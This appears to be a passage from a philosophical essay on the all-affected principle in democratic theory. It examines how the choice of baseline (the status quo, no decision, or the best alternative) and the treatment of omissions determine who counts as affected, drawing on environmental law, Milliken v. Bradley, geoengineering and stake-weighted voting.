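*Harming In Context* (Norcross 2005) holds that an act harms a person if it leaves her worse off than the appropriate alternative would have, and that what people are talking about helps determine which alternative is appropriate. Eggleston quotes a later example in which Norcross's father writes a will leaving him half the estate. Without a will he would have inherited all of it, but he has been a bad son and deserves none. It is true to say that the will harmed him when people are discussing his plans for the whole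 estate, and that it benefited him when they are discussing his conduct.

Eggleston finds this result strange, because a speaker could truthfully say on Monday that an act harmed someone and truthfully deny it on Tuesday. Norcross (2025), in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, replies that ordinary words often work this way. A politician who tells two audiences "my proposal is popular" may be right the first time and wrong the second, because the sentence means "popular with you".

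That is a decent defence of a view about the word "harm", but it does not work for an electoral roll, because the town holds one vote with one list of voters. If who is affected depends on the alternative people have in mind, then whoever frames the discussion decides who can vote. Ana would count as unaffected if the mayor talked only about the neighbours' dam, but as the most affected person in town if the mayor talked about the untouched valley. Immerman raises a similar doubt in ethics about whether what we morally ought to do depends on conversational context.

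This does not refute Norcross's deeper claim that the basic facts are comparisons. For example, one act may leave a person worse off than a second act would and better off than a third would. He illustrates this with a sadistic experiment in which an agent faces a hundred buttons numbered 0 to 99. If she presses none, a victim suffers agony. Button 99 reduces the pain very slightly, and each lower number reduces it further. She presses 99, although button 0 would have spared the victim all pain.

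Eggleston defends the verdict that she benefits the victim, but insists that this does not excuse her. Norcross answers that in that case, calling it a benefit adds nothing useful, because we can already see from the list of options that she did nearly the worst thing she could.

The no-decision baseline can fail even with a single agent, when the outcome without the decision is already terrible. Suppose a victim will suffer pain of 100 unless the agent presses a numbered button, which sets the pain to that number. If the threshold for being affected is a change of 5, pressing 99 does not affect the victim on this baseline, because it changes the pain by only 1, even though pressing 0 would have spared them all of it. Counting everyone whom any button could affect would include the victim, because pressing 0 changes the pain by 100.

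### What "without the decision" leaves open

The phrase "without the decision" can mean several things. Suppose a council replaces its large subsidised bus with a minibus, and a regular passenger's wellbeing is then 6. If "without the decision" means that no bus runs, her wellbeing would have been 2, so the decision helps her. If it means that the old bus keeps running, her wellbeing would have been 8, so the decision hurts her. If it means that a private company takes over the route at a higher fare, her wellbeing might have been 6, in which case the decision makes her no better or worse off. If only people who lose from a decision get a say in it, she gets a say only on the second reading.

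Philosophers face the same problem, because "if the act had not been performed" could mean that the agent was there and did nothing, or that the agent was never there. Norcross adds a bystander to the button case to show that these two readings can give opposite answers. The bystander left when the agent sat down, but would otherwise have taken her place and pressed 0. Pressing 99 therefore benefits the victim slightly compared with the agent sitting still, but harms the victim enormously compared with the agent's absence.

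Governments need an answer to this question because their officials have to describe what "no action" would involve. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of their major actions, and regulations under the act required them to include an alternative of taking no action. In 1981 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversaw these studies, published answers to forty common questions about them. In the third answer, the Council interpreted "no action" in two ways.

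When an agency revises its plan for land it already manages, "no action" means that the present management continues. The Council called studying an alternative with no management at all "a useless academic exercise". When someone wants permission for a new project, "no action" means that the project does not go ahead. The Council added that the study should then include what other people would predictably do as a result. For example, if refusing permission for a railway would lead to a new road and more lorries, the agency should analyse those effects.

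The railway is a preemption case. A villager beside the proposed line might be at 5 with the trains and at 5 with the lorries, so any list based on the difference between the two would leave her out. The American procedure avoids this because it lets the public comment on a draft study without first proving that the project affects them.

Congress amended the statute itself in 2023. When a study's alternatives include taking no action, the study must now analyze "any negative environmental impacts of not implementing the proposed agency action." Such a study must therefore consider someone like Ben, whom the river will flood if nothing gets built. The clause does not require an analysis of the good effects of taking no action, though. In 2025 the Council removed the regulations that the forty answers had interpreted, leaving agencies to rely on the statute and their own procedures. The 2023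 clause remained in force because it is in the Act.

The European Union's directive on environmental impact assessment, as amended in 2014, requires a developer to describe the current state of the environment (the "baseline scenario") and to outline how it would probably evolve without the project. A report on the river-town dam would therefore need something like both the "now" column and the "nothing" column. The second requirement covers natural changes that the developer can assess with reasonable effort, so it applies more clearly to the floods than to the neighbours' dam.

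The directive also comes close to the all-affected principle. It gives rights to take part in the procedure to "the public concerned", defined as people whom the decision affects or is likely to affect, or who have an interest in it. The definition does not specify a baseline, but this matters less because people can also qualify by having an interest.

Circular A-4, from the White House budget office, is the main guidance on assessing the costs and benefits of American regulations. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the office to withdraw a 2023 revision and reinstate the 2003 text. Under that text, the baseline is the best assessment of how the world would look without the proposed action, which may differ from the present. When more than one baseline is reasonable and the choice matters, the agency should consider using several.

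Continuing the old policy can mean continuing it as written or as applied. The Circular's example is a 1998 rule on disposing of PCBs, a family of toxic industrial chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency compared the new rule with a literal reading of its 1979 rule, and separately with the laxer way it had been applying that rule. The difference between the literal reading and the practice was worth more than $500 million a year.

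The Circular also deals with preemption. Sometimes a regulation only repeats what a statute would require anyway, so it imposes no costs compared with a world without the regulation. For those cases, the 2003 text tells agencies to use a baseline from before the statute, which treats the statute and the regulation as one decision, much as a joint vote would treat the two towns.

### The world that nobody observes

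All these procedures depend on a forecast of what would happen without the decision, and for individuals that forecast can be impossible to check even afterwards. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, use clinical trials to explain why. Counterfactual harm occurs when a patient does worse on a treatment than the same patient would have done without it. Since each patient either gets the treatment or does not, nobody sees both outcomes.

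Suppose 10 out of every 100 patients die with a treatment and 10 out of every 100 die without it. The treatment may have made no difference to anyone, or it may have killed 10 people who would have lived and saved 10 who would have died. The death rates are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them whether the treatment affected 0 or 20 people in each hundred.

Sarvet and Stensrud offer another definition of harm, based on the average outcome expected for patients with the same known features. Trials can estimate that average, so a council could use it to list in advance who would be affected. But under this definition, a town that switched to a water treatment with the same death rate as the old one would have nobody to consult, even though some residents might die who would otherwise have lived.

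### Solar geoengineering

The choice between the present and the otherwise-expected future as a baseline matters most when the two will be very different. Solar geoengineering means cooling the earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example with sulphur particles high in the atmosphere, without removing the greenhouse gases that cause the warming. Fung and Gray open their discussion with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock* (2021), in which a Texan billionaire starts doing this alone with an enormous gun, and other countries respond by sending spies and, in one case, soldiers.

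Fung and Gray conclude that everyone in the world should have a say, because the project affects everyone. Their description of the winners uses two baselines. In some places the climate "becomes milder" than it is today, while other places are "spared" the destruction that rising seas would have caused without the project. The invented figures below, again out of 10, show each comparison separately.

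| | Now | 2060 without the gun | 2060 with the gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-lying delta | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Cold northern farmland | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Rain-fed plain | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Dry savanna | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Stormy coast | 8 | 8 | 5 |

Compared with the present climate, the gun affects the plain, the savanna and the coast, all for the worse. Compared with the climate that would otherwise come, it affects the delta, the northern farmland, the savanna and the coast. The plain is not affected on the second comparison because its rains fail either way. The delta is affected because the gun saves it, and the northern farmers are affected because they lose the warmer climate they would otherwise have had. The savanna loses on the first comparison and gains on the second. Its government is right that the climate has got worse since the firing began, and the billionaire is right that it would have been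 worse still without the gun.

The second list is better for the narrow question of whether to fire the gun. People on the plain have good reason to complain about emissions, but stopping the billionaire would not bring back their rain. The northern farmers do have something at stake, and hearing them does not commit anyone to protecting a gain that would come from other people's pollution.

The second list still depends on what "without the gun" means. The middle column might be based on governments keeping their current climate policies or on their abandoning them, and the delta's 3 would change with that assumption. The column might also have to include a rival's programme. If some government would have launched an identical one the following year, the billionaire's gun makes almost no lasting difference to anyone, so all five places lose their claim to a say in what he does, despite their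 very different fortunes. As with the two dams, the remedy would be for everyone able to launch to decide jointly.

Now suppose the gun has been firing for thirty years and the world's governments meet to decide whether to stop it. Greenhouse gases have kept building up, so stopping would quickly release decades of held-back warming, which is the shock in Stephenson's title. If "without the decision" means the existing policy continues, the baseline is the cooled climate. A vote to stop would then affect the delta and most other places, while a vote to keep firing would affect nobody, including the people on the stormy coast.

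## Does a decision to do nothing affect anyone?

On the no-decision baseline, the river town's choice to build nothing affects nobody, not even Ben, who falls to 4 when his house floods. This is only because nothing gets built by default. Suppose the grant's rules required the barrier to be built unless the council objected by June. A vote to object would then affect Ben, who would otherwise have stayed at 10, and Cleo, who would otherwise have dropped to 6, even though Ben's house floods in both cases.

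"Doing nothing" also covers different situations that all leave Ben at 4. The council might debate both projects and vote them down. The chair, who owns a waterfront hotel and doesn't want a wall in front of it, might keep flooding off the agenda so that there is no vote. Or the council members might not know that the floods are getting worse, because nobody has looked at the river gauges for years.

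It is easy to call the vote a decision because, as Shepherd points out in *Causalism and Intentional Omission*, agents sometimes intentionally omit to act. The unread gauges are harder to classify. Lagerspetz describes the usual version of the all-affected principle as giving rights to people subject to an influence that originates in intentional human action, and nobody intended anything about the river. Benchimol (2012), in *The Significance of Unintentional Omission*, finds a similar puzzle about blame, since many people would say that we are responsible only for what we intentionally choose to do. The hotel owner's agenda lies somewhere between the two, and political scientists have argued about such cases since the 1960s.

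### Keeping a matter off the agenda

That argument began as a dispute over how to find out who runs a town. *Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962) noted that sociologists usually found power concentrated in a few hands, while political scientists tended to find it widely spread. Dahl, one of the political scientists, judged who had influence in New Haven by looking at who had successfully initiated decisions about redevelopment, schools and party nominations.

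Bachrach and Baratz objected that this method finds power only where there is a decision to study. Their *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963) describes "nondecision-making" as confining decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. In their example, from a study of a small town called Springdale, the school administrators had serious grievances but kept quiet because they knew that rural values prevailed, that the town settled every issue by unanimous vote, and that few professionals held leading posts.

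The only decision in Springdale was the administrators' own decision not to complain. Nobody turned them down or shut them out of a meeting. If the all-affected principle gives people a say only in decisions, the administrators had nothing to claim a say in.

Bachrach and Baratz distinguish this from "deciding not to act", which is what the town does when it votes the dam down. They also answer the complaint that nobody can observe something that did not happen, arguing that a researcher can observe both the grievance and the rules and values that stop it from becoming an issue.

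Their account leaves unsettled whether a nondecision needs someone to make it. "Manipulating" suggests that it does, as with the hotel owner, but they also hold that a community's existing bias can be enough to suppress a grievance, as in Springdale. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the concept was confused and that ordinary analysis of decisions could meet any demands it made. The objection is fair in the hotel owner's case, because leaving an item off an agenda is itself a decision, and we can ask whom it affects. It is less convincing for Springdale, where there is no identifiable person or moment of decision.

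### The Detroit schools

Hayward (2024) argues in *Cities, Structural Power, and the All-Affected Principle* that the all-affected principle also fails to account for people who are significantly affected by arrangements that nobody chose, or that somebody chose long ago for unrelated reasons. Her example is the dispute that ended in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Milliken v. Bradley* (1974).

In April 1970 Detroit's school board adopted a plan to desegregate some of its high schools, and the Michigan legislature passed a law that delayed it. That August the Detroit branch of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People and local parents and pupils sued state officials and the board, arguing that official policy had segregated the city's schools.

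According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Milliken v. Bradley*, the plaintiffs presented evidence on both housing discrimination and the defendants' own decisions during a 41-day trial in 1971. Judge Roth found that the school board had given white pupils in changing neighbourhoods a way out of mostly Black schools, and had bused Black pupils past closer white schools that had room for them. He also found that government "actions and inaction at all levels" had combined with the practices of lenders and estate agents to segregate neighbourhoods across the whole metropolitan area.

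Roth then looked for a remedy. In March 1972 he concluded that even the best plan confined to Detroit would lead more white families to leave the city. In June he marked out a larger area that combined Detroit, which had about 276,000 pupils, with 53 suburban districts that had about 503,000. A federal appeals court agreed in 1973 that only a plan crossing the district lines was feasible, though it wanted the suburban districts to have a hearing.

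The Supreme Court reversed this by five votes to four. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a court could impose a remedy across district lines only if racially discriminatory acts had caused segregation between districts, or if officials had drawn the lines on the basis of race. Nobody had shown either. "Neutral legislation" had set Detroit's boundaries more than a century before, and the defendants had "no constitutional duty" to provide for the city's Black pupils in the suburban counties.

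Burger wrote that a remedy should restore victims to "the position they would have occupied in the absence of such conduct". This is a selective no-decision baseline. A judge applying it imagines Detroit without the discriminatory acts but with the boundary still in place, because drawing the boundary was not a discriminatory act. By that comparison, leaving the boundary alone affects nobody, for the same reason that the town's inaction does not affect Ben.

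As Hayward acknowledges, the Court was interpreting the Constitution, not working out who should have a say. It also did not rule on Roth's finding about housing, because the appeals court had not relied on that evidence. Still, the case shows that a rule covering only identifiable acts can leave out most of what shapes people's lives.

Justice Potter Stewart attributed the growing Black majority in Detroit's schools to "unknown and perhaps unknowable factors" such as migration and birth rates. Hayward thinks some of the causes are well known. From the mid-1930s, the Federal Housing Administration required property valuations to reflect any "incompatible racial and social groups" nearby. It insured the mortgages on a third of new American homes over the next three decades. A white family that wanted a government-backed mortgage in Detroit had to buy in an all-white area, and many bought in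 the new suburbs. Once there, they had reasons to defend the school boundary that were unrelated to the original reasons for drawing it.

Hayward therefore uses "nondecision" for more than the hotel owner's trick with the agenda. She includes a government's failure to counter the flight of jobs and money from the city or to desegregate schools across district lines. She adds what the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu called doxa, assumptions so familiar that people take them for facts of nature. Residents of Grosse Pointe, a wealthy suburb on Detroit's border, may see the district line as marking where the good schools happen to be, and not as part of the reason they are good.

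Hayward proposes that people should have an adequate and equal capacity to shape the power relations that limit what they can do, whether or not those relations come from a decision. Voting is part of this, and she discusses the legal scholar Gerald Frug's idea of giving residents several votes to cast in any local election in their metropolitan area. A Detroiter could then vote on Grosse Pointe's zoning, though she warns that rich suburbanites might use their votes to run Detroit. She also suggests helping people to bring claims in court, protecting strikes and protests, and sharing tax revenue between districts. She admits that her version makes the principle harder to realize.

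Hayward is right that confining the principle to explicit decisions favours whoever benefits from existing arrangements. But her version still needs a baseline. How much a Detroit pupil loses because of the district line depends on the alternative, which could be one school system for the whole area or the same line with shared tax revenue. Every arrangement also limits someone. Merging the districts would limit what Grosse Pointe's parents could do, so showing that a power relation constrains people does not tell us which of them has the stronger claim.

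### Barry, Carlos and the plant

Hayward's broad use of "nondecision" also raises a problem about causation. Lagerspetz reports that, on the standard approaches, a non-event cannot be a link in a causal chain. If that is right, it is unclear how failing to redraw a boundary could affect anyone. Ordinary speech suggests that it can, since people often say that someone's failure to act caused a disaster. In *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory* (2002), McGrath explains why this view is harder to defend than it looks. The argument became a 2005 article, *Causation by Omission*.

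Barry promises to water Alice's plant but does not, and it dies. Most people would say that his failure to water it caused its death. But Carlos, who lives in Australia and has never heard of Alice, did not water it either, and the plant would have lived if he had. If Barry's omission is a cause because watering would have saved the plant, then so is Carlos's, and so is everyone else's. So either omissions are never causes, or far more of them are causes than people usually think.

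Either answer creates a problem for the all-affected principle. If omissions cause nothing, and affecting people means causing something to happen to them, then refusing flood protection never affects anyone. If every omission counts as a cause, then everyone who could have helped me but didn't has affected me. I would then have a claim to a say in what each of them did that day, which brings back Goodin's nearly universal electorate.

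The philosopher David Lewis accepted that causation by omission is very common, but thought that we have no reason to mention most of it. McGrath replies that Alice would sincerely deny that Carlos caused the death, not just leave him unmentioned. Helen Beebee holds instead that omissions explain events without causing them. McGrath answers that Carlos's omission should then explain the death just as well as Barry's does.

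McGrath's own solution is that an omission causes an event if the missing act would have prevented it and if, by some standard actually in force, it would have been normal for that act to prevent it. Promises set such standards, which is why Barry's failure counts as a cause and Carlos's does not. The standard need not be moral, since an alarm clock that fails to ring can make someone late. Nor does it depend on what was likely. McGrath imagines Larry, who promises to water plants because he enjoys seeing them die. Nobody who knew Larry would have expected him to water them, but his failure to do so still killed the plant.

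Habits can set standards too. A hiker who waters a wild plant every week and then forgets has caused its death, even though he owed the plant nothing. Vaassen (2022), in *Absence and Abnormality*, cites a series of experiments indicating that norms influence which absences people regard as causes.

This gives the answer most people would want for the river town. If the council has the job of protecting homes, its inaction caused Ben's loss, and the inaction of a stranger in Australia did not. But people may be disputing the standards in force. American school districts customarily educated only their own children, so by that standard Grosse Pointe's failure to educate Detroit's caused nothing. On McGrath's account, inaction needs to breach only one standard to be a cause, so a critic could appeal to equal treatment instead of custom. People who disagree about what a government ought to do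 would then also disagree about whom its inaction affected.

Vaassen's objection uses the example of a double-action revolver, in which pulling the trigger draws the hammer back and immediately releases it. A catch called the sear could hold the hammer in place, and the gun fires because it doesn't, so the absence of a block is one cause of the shot. But in this type of revolver, the sear would stop a shot only if the mechanism jammed. Blocking the shot would not be normal, so on McGrath's account the absence of a block is not a cause.

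Public offices can work the same way. Suppose a benefits office follows its rules and rejects every application that lacks a street address, and a homeless applicant goes hungry. Paying her would have been an error, so by the office's own standards the missing payment did not cause her hunger. McGrath could appeal to another standard, perhaps a moral one, but that again raises the question of what the office should have done.

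In a related dispute among lawyers, Andrew Simester holds that omissions can cause outcomes. Stark (2025), in *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, asks for a fuller explanation of why the law should treat them as causes when it could treat them as a separate ground of responsibility for results. A democratic theorist could likewise do without the causal claim, because the stake test can count doing nothing as an option whether or not it causes anything. But the test applies only if someone made a decision, and even Carlos could have flown to Alice's house, so the theorist still has to say which failures to act count as decisions.

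### When is inaction a decision?

Three possible tests are whether the body considered acting and chose not to, whether it had the power to act, and whether it had a duty to act. The table applies them to the river town's council, assuming that it has both the power and the duty to protect homes from floods. It also applies them to a foreign charity that could have paid for a barrier but has never heard of the town.

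| Why nothing gets built | Considered it | Had the power | Had a duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council votes both projects down | yes | yes | yes |
| The chair keeps flooding off the agenda | only the chair | yes | yes |
| Nobody reads the gauges | no | yes | yes |
| The charity has never heard of the town | no | yes | no |

Where the answer is yes, there is a decision, and the stake test gives Ana, Ben and Cleo a claim to a say in it. Otherwise, nobody has a claim.

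Asking whether a body considered the matter is practical because there is usually a date and a record. But the test rewards ignorance. Under it, a council that stops reading its river gauges no longer affects the people on the low bank, while a council that looks hard for problems finds its electorate growing with each one it discovers. A legal requirement to study a "no action" alternative helps only after somebody has proposed a project.

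The power test closes that loophole and gives a sensible result in Detroit. Michigan's school districts were agencies of the state, so the legislature could have merged them or redrawn their boundaries. Leaving the boundaries alone was therefore a decision, and it gave pupils on both sides a claim to a say. But a legislature fails to pass countless possible laws every day, and under this test each failure is a decision. The charity has also made a decision under this test, as has every other donor in the world.

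Hultin Rosenberg's limit to what a state has the legal authority and capacity to do would exclude the charity. Applied to the suburbs, though, the reasoning would be circular, since the boundary itself was the reason Grosse Pointe's board had no authority over Detroit's children. Michigan had a legislature above both districts, but two countries usually have nothing comparable above them, so under this limit leaving a border where it is would often be nobody's decision.

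A duty test avoids both the wilful ignorance and the endless list of donors. It is also close to the reasoning in *Milliken*, where the lack of a constitutional duty excused the suburbs. The best objection is that people often want a say because they disagree about what a government owes them. Under the test, if the council has no duty to build a clinic, its refusal to build one does not affect Dov, so he has no say in whether it should take on that duty. If it already has the duty, he may need a court to enforce it more than he needs a vote.

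The power test seems the best guide to whose interests are at stake, but it is a poor guide to who should vote, because nobody can hold a vote on everything a government has left undone. Perry's suggestion that different effects justify different kinds of influence is useful here. People who stand to gain or lose from something the council could do, but has not considered, could have the right to force it onto the agenda, for example by petition. Everyone with a stake in the options could then vote. This would help Ben against the hotel owner. It would help less in Springdale, where the administrators could have complained but had good reason to think complaining would do no good.

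### Doing and allowing

It may still seem that the town would treat Ana worse by building the dam and flooding her farm than it would treat Ben by doing nothing and letting the river flood his house. Many people think it is worse to make something bad happen than to allow it. McGrath describes two cases. In one, Jim does not send a charity $40 that would save a child's life. In the other, he shoots a child who is about to steal $40 from his wallet. Jim keeps his $40 and a child dies in both cases, but almost everyone judges the shooting far more harshly.

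This difference does not match the difference between acting and not acting. In another of McGrath's cases, a man signs a form telling doctors not to restart his wife's heart, and she dies. Signing is an act, but he allows her to die. The philosopher Philippa Foot explained such cases by saying that we can allow something either by failing to prevent it or by removing an obstacle to it. McGrath goes further and argues that making and allowing overlap, and that, other things being equal, making something bad happen is not always worse than allowing it.

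Solar geoengineering shows that allowing something to happen can affect people. If the governments voted to stop the sulphur gun after thirty years, they would remove an obstacle and let through the warming it had held back. In Foot's terms they would be allowing the warming, but their vote would plainly affect the people of the low-lying delta. If allowing something never affected anyone, those people would have no claim to a say.

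Someone who thinks that doing harm is worse could still argue that Ana deserves more than Ben, perhaps a veto over the dam or compensation for her farm. That is a reasonable argument about how much protection she should get, but Ben still has a claim to take part. He has 6 points at stake whether the council votes the projects down, the hotel owner hides them, or nobody reads the gauges. The councillors who never looked may deserve less blame than the hotel owner because of what they knew and intended, but that doesn't change Ben's stake.

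## Is a person affected if another option would have treated them differently?

Ben's 6 points are the difference between how he would fare under two of the council's options, so measuring them doesn't require knowing how he used to live or forecasting what would have happened without the council. The best-alternative baseline also compares options with each other, but "best" can mean best overall, as in the river-town lists, or best for the person in question.

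The two meanings give different answers when an option helps only one person. Suppose the national grant could pay for Dov's clinic instead of flood defences, and the clinic would change nothing for anyone else. Fay is at 5 and Eve is at 9 whatever happens, so the table leaves out their rows, but the totals include their numbers.

| | Nothing | Dam | Barrier | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
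| Ben | 4 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Cleo | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Dov | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 41 | 39 | 43 | 42 |

With any difference counting as an effect, the two meanings of "best" give these lists.

| The town chooses | Compared with the best other option overall | Compared with each person's own best other option |
|---|---|---|
| Dam | Ana, Cleo | Ana, Dov |
| Barrier | Ben, Cleo, Dov | Cleo, Dov |
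| Clinic | Ben, Cleo, Dov | Ben, Dov |
| Nothing | Ben, Cleo | Ben, Dov |

If the town builds the dam, Dov stays at 3, where he has always been. The clinic would have raised him to 4, so the dam affects him if the baseline is the option best for him. Economists call what someone gives up by choosing one thing over another an opportunity cost, though here the town makes the choice and Dov loses out.

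The overall comparison also counts forgone benefits as effects, but only the benefits of the runner-up. Dov therefore counts as affected if the town builds the barrier, because the clinic has the next highest total, but not if it builds the dam. The clinic was available in both cases, and it is hard to see why his claim should depend on whether the clinic ranked first or second among the rejected options.

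The overall comparison also needs a standard for ranking the options. The barrier is best if the town wants the highest total. Someone who thinks the town should first help whoever is worst off would choose the clinic, where nobody is below 4. The dam affects Ana and Cleo if it is compared with the barrier, but Ana, Ben and Dov if it is compared with the clinic. The town's argument is partly about how to weigh a poor man's clinic against dry houses, so that question would have to be settled before anyone could tell who should take part in the argument.

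### Rejected candidates

Measuring from each person's own best option avoids that problem, but it counts people as affected very often. Suppose five people apply for a job, and each is at 4 without it and at 7 with it. On the status quo baseline, the appointment affects only the person who gets the job. On the best-option baseline, it affects all five, because each of the other four could have been at 7.

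Miller uses appointments as a counterexample to the all-affected principle. A selection committee should consider each applicant on their merits, but nobody thinks the applicants should sit on the committee. Similarly, the employees of firms bidding for a government contract may have a lot of money at stake, but nobody thinks they should help award the contract.

These examples are a problem for theorists who count forgone benefits, but not for those who measure losses from the status quo, who never counted the rejected applicants as affected because they are no worse off than before. Theorists who count forgone benefits could answer that an application and an interview are already forms of influence, much as Arrhenius treats the suitors' poems. Miller's explanation seems better. He thinks that someone with interests at stake can usually demand that the decision-makers give those interests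 proper consideration, sometimes that they consult her, and only in a narrower range of cases that they let her join them in deciding.

### How the stake test works

Arrhenius does not look for a single best alternative. He states the stake test in words and illustrates it with two policies. With more options, the formula that listed the affected residents of the river town can also measure the size of person i's stake, which is

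s(i) = max v(i, y) − min v(i, y)

where y runs over the option set, and i is affected if s(i) is at least t. In the four-option version of the river town, Ana has 8 at stake, Ben 6, Cleo 4 and Dov 1, while Fay and Eve have nothing.

A person's stake is the largest difference for her between any two options, so measuring it doesn't require treating one option as normal. If a theorist uses one of the options as a baseline, such as doing nothing, no decision can move a person further from it than her stake. So anyone who counts as affected compared with that baseline also passes the stake test at the same threshold.

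The people who pass the stake test are exactly those whom some choice would affect when compared with their own best option. If the decision-maker chooses the option that is worst for Ana, her best other option is the best of all for her, so the gap equals her stake, and no other choice could produce a wider one. In the table of lists, the right-hand column includes Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dov somewhere in its four rows, and those are the four people with a stake. All five job applicants therefore pass the stake test too, so a theorist who adopts it still has to deal with Miller's selection committee.

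Arrhenius relies on the stake test to answer another threat of regress. Suppose option A gives two voters 1 each and a third voter 0, while option B gives the first two 0 and the third 1. Everyone has 1 at stake, so each should have one vote. If the second voter backs A and the third backs B, the first voter's choice decides the result and so affects the other two. The principle then seems to give them a say in how she votes, and then a say in the vote about her vote, and so on.

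He answers that a vote about her vote can only end in A or B. Everyone would again have 1 at stake and should have the same influence as before, so the extra votes only repeat the original one. He also suggests that deciding how to cast your own vote is a basic interest, which would stop the regress at the first step. The reply about stakes works because the possible outcomes are the same at every step, so it doesn't help when an earlier decision determines the later options.

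### How the option set can include everyone

If the town votes on the dam, the barrier and doing nothing, Dov has nothing at stake. But he did have a stake in the council's decision about whether to put the clinic on the list of options, provided the clinic had some chance of winning. People whose projects the council never discussed also had a stake in the decision about what went on its agenda that day.

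Goodin argued in 2007 for counting everyone whom a decision could affect, and he took these steps as far as they go. What the town might have decided depends on what someone could have proposed, and on who could have proposed what to discuss. He concludes that everyone in the world should ideally be able to vote on any proposal or "any proposal for proposals" (quoted in Lagerspetz). In the river town, the money could compensate Fay for her fish, go directly to Eve as a cheque, or pay for a hospital on another continent. If the options include everything the money could do, everyone has some stake in the decision.

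Goodin accepts this conclusion, though many people would take it as a reason to reject the principle. He admits that a worldwide vote on everything is impractical, and suggests asking which feasible arrangements would come closest. In a chapter of the volume Bowman edited, Goodin argues that territorial electorates used to be a fair approximation because neighbours had the most frequent and far-reaching dealings with each other, so giving everyone nearby a vote roughly meant giving one to everyone affected. He thinks globalization has ended that, and that the reasons for local electorates now favour giving votes to people beyond the state's borders.

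Lagerspetz makes two objections to Goodin's reading. The first is that it defeats the purpose of the principle, which attracted people because they hoped it would show where to draw the boundaries between electorates. On Goodin's reading there should ideally be no boundaries, so if people have to draw some for practical reasons, they must decide where on other grounds. The second objection is that "closest" has no clear meaning. If humankind cannot vote on some matter, it does not follow that a nation should vote on it rather than a town, because whatever made a world vote impractical or wrong may also count against a national one.

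A defender of Goodin could try to use stakes to measure closeness. In the four-option town, an electorate of all six residents covers all 19 points at stake but includes Eve and Fay, who have none. An electorate of Ana, Ben and Cleo covers 18 points and includes no one without a stake, but it excludes Dov, who has 1 point. To rank the two, someone has to decide whether excluding Dov is worse than including Eve and Fay. The stakes alone do not settle that, so Lagerspetz's objection holds against equal votes.

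Unequal votes make the problem easier, because a person with no stake gets no weight, so including them on the electoral roll does no harm. Angell and Huseby contrast their proportional weights with a proposal by Goodin and Tanasoca, who would give everyone the same total voting power to divide among all the decisions that affect them. That keeps people equal overall, and would let a universal electorate use most of its votes on local decisions. But if Ana had to vote on the dam and on the closure of her hospital in the same year, she would have to divide her votes, so the threat to her hospital would reduce her say over her farm.

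Weights based on stakes could seem to favour the rich, since a billionaire with property in forty towns has a stake in the decisions of all forty. Angell and Huseby reply that a large sum of money is not necessarily a strong interest, and that gains in autonomy plausibly matter more to people who have little of it. Their reply concerns what the scale v measures. If v measured dollars, the stake test would give the billionaire far more influence.

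If the options include every use of an hour or a dollar, the test applies to private decisions too. Lars Bergström objected that everyone makes many decisions that affect other people, and that hardly anyone would want all those affected to make them collectively. Arrhenius answers that individual freedom is itself a basic interest, so individuals should have most of the influence over many of their own decisions and complete control of some. If that interest counts, I can have far more at stake in how I spend my Saturday than the stranger I might have helped, though the stranger still has some stake.

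### Which choice is at hand?

Miller argued that the only sure way to avoid circularity was to include every human being. Arrhenius calls this a false dichotomy, because a theorist can limit the comparison to the choice at hand. A patient on another continent has no claim to vote on the dam, because the town is not choosing between a dam and her hospital.

As an alternative, he suggests counting possible stakes but reducing each person's influence to match the probability that their interests are at stake. Suppose there is one chance in 10,000 that the town would spend the grant on a hospital abroad, which would raise each of 20,000 patients by 5 points. Each patient's weight is then 5/10,000, or 0.0005, and all of them together have a weight of 10. Ana, Ben and Cleo have 18 between them, so the patients do not outweigh the people on the river, as they would if each had a full vote.

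The probability depends on the council, though. The patients get more influence if the councillors are generous enough that they might give the money away, and none if the councillors would never think of it. Who counts would then depend partly on what the decision-makers are likely to decide, a milder form of the decision-dependence that the stake test was meant to remove. Indifferent councillors would also benefit, because they would not have to give the patients any influence.

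Counting only the options in the actual choice avoids this, but someone then has to decide which options those are. The narrowest answer is to include only the options on the ballot. This lets the people who write the ballot choose the voters, as when the council leaves the clinic off the list and Dov loses his claim.

Whoever writes the ballot can also change people's influence by adding an option that nobody wants. With the original three options and votes weighted by stakes, the barrier wins because only Cleo's 4 is cast against it. Suppose a consultant adds a waterfront road that would demolish Cleo's café and put her at 0, while leaving everyone else where they would be if the town did nothing. Cleo's stake is now 10. If the town calculates the weights with the road included, then drops it because nobody supports it, opposition is 10 to the barrier, 8 to the dam and 6 to doing nothing,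 so the town does nothing and Ben's house floods.

The obvious fix is to recalculate the stakes once the road is ruled out, which returns Cleo to 4. An option would then need some prospect of adoption before it could affect anyone's weight. But whether an option has that prospect again depends partly on the people deciding, so a clinic that the council refuses to take seriously would fail the condition just as the road does.

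On the widest answer, everything the body has the power to do is an option, so much of Goodin's electorate is included again. Hultin Rosenberg's limit to options within the body's legal authority and capacity falls between that and a limit to the options on the ballot. If the grant allows the clinic, the clinic is an option whatever the council thinks of it, so this limit is harder for a chair to manipulate than the ballot. It is easier to tell whether doing nothing is an option when the body is voting on a particular project, which it can plainly reject, than when nobody has proposed anything.

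Owen's defence of the "actually affected" reading in *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* leads to the same question. If "actually affected" means having something at stake in the choice people actually face, the phrase is coherent, but it determines who is affected only when the options are definite.

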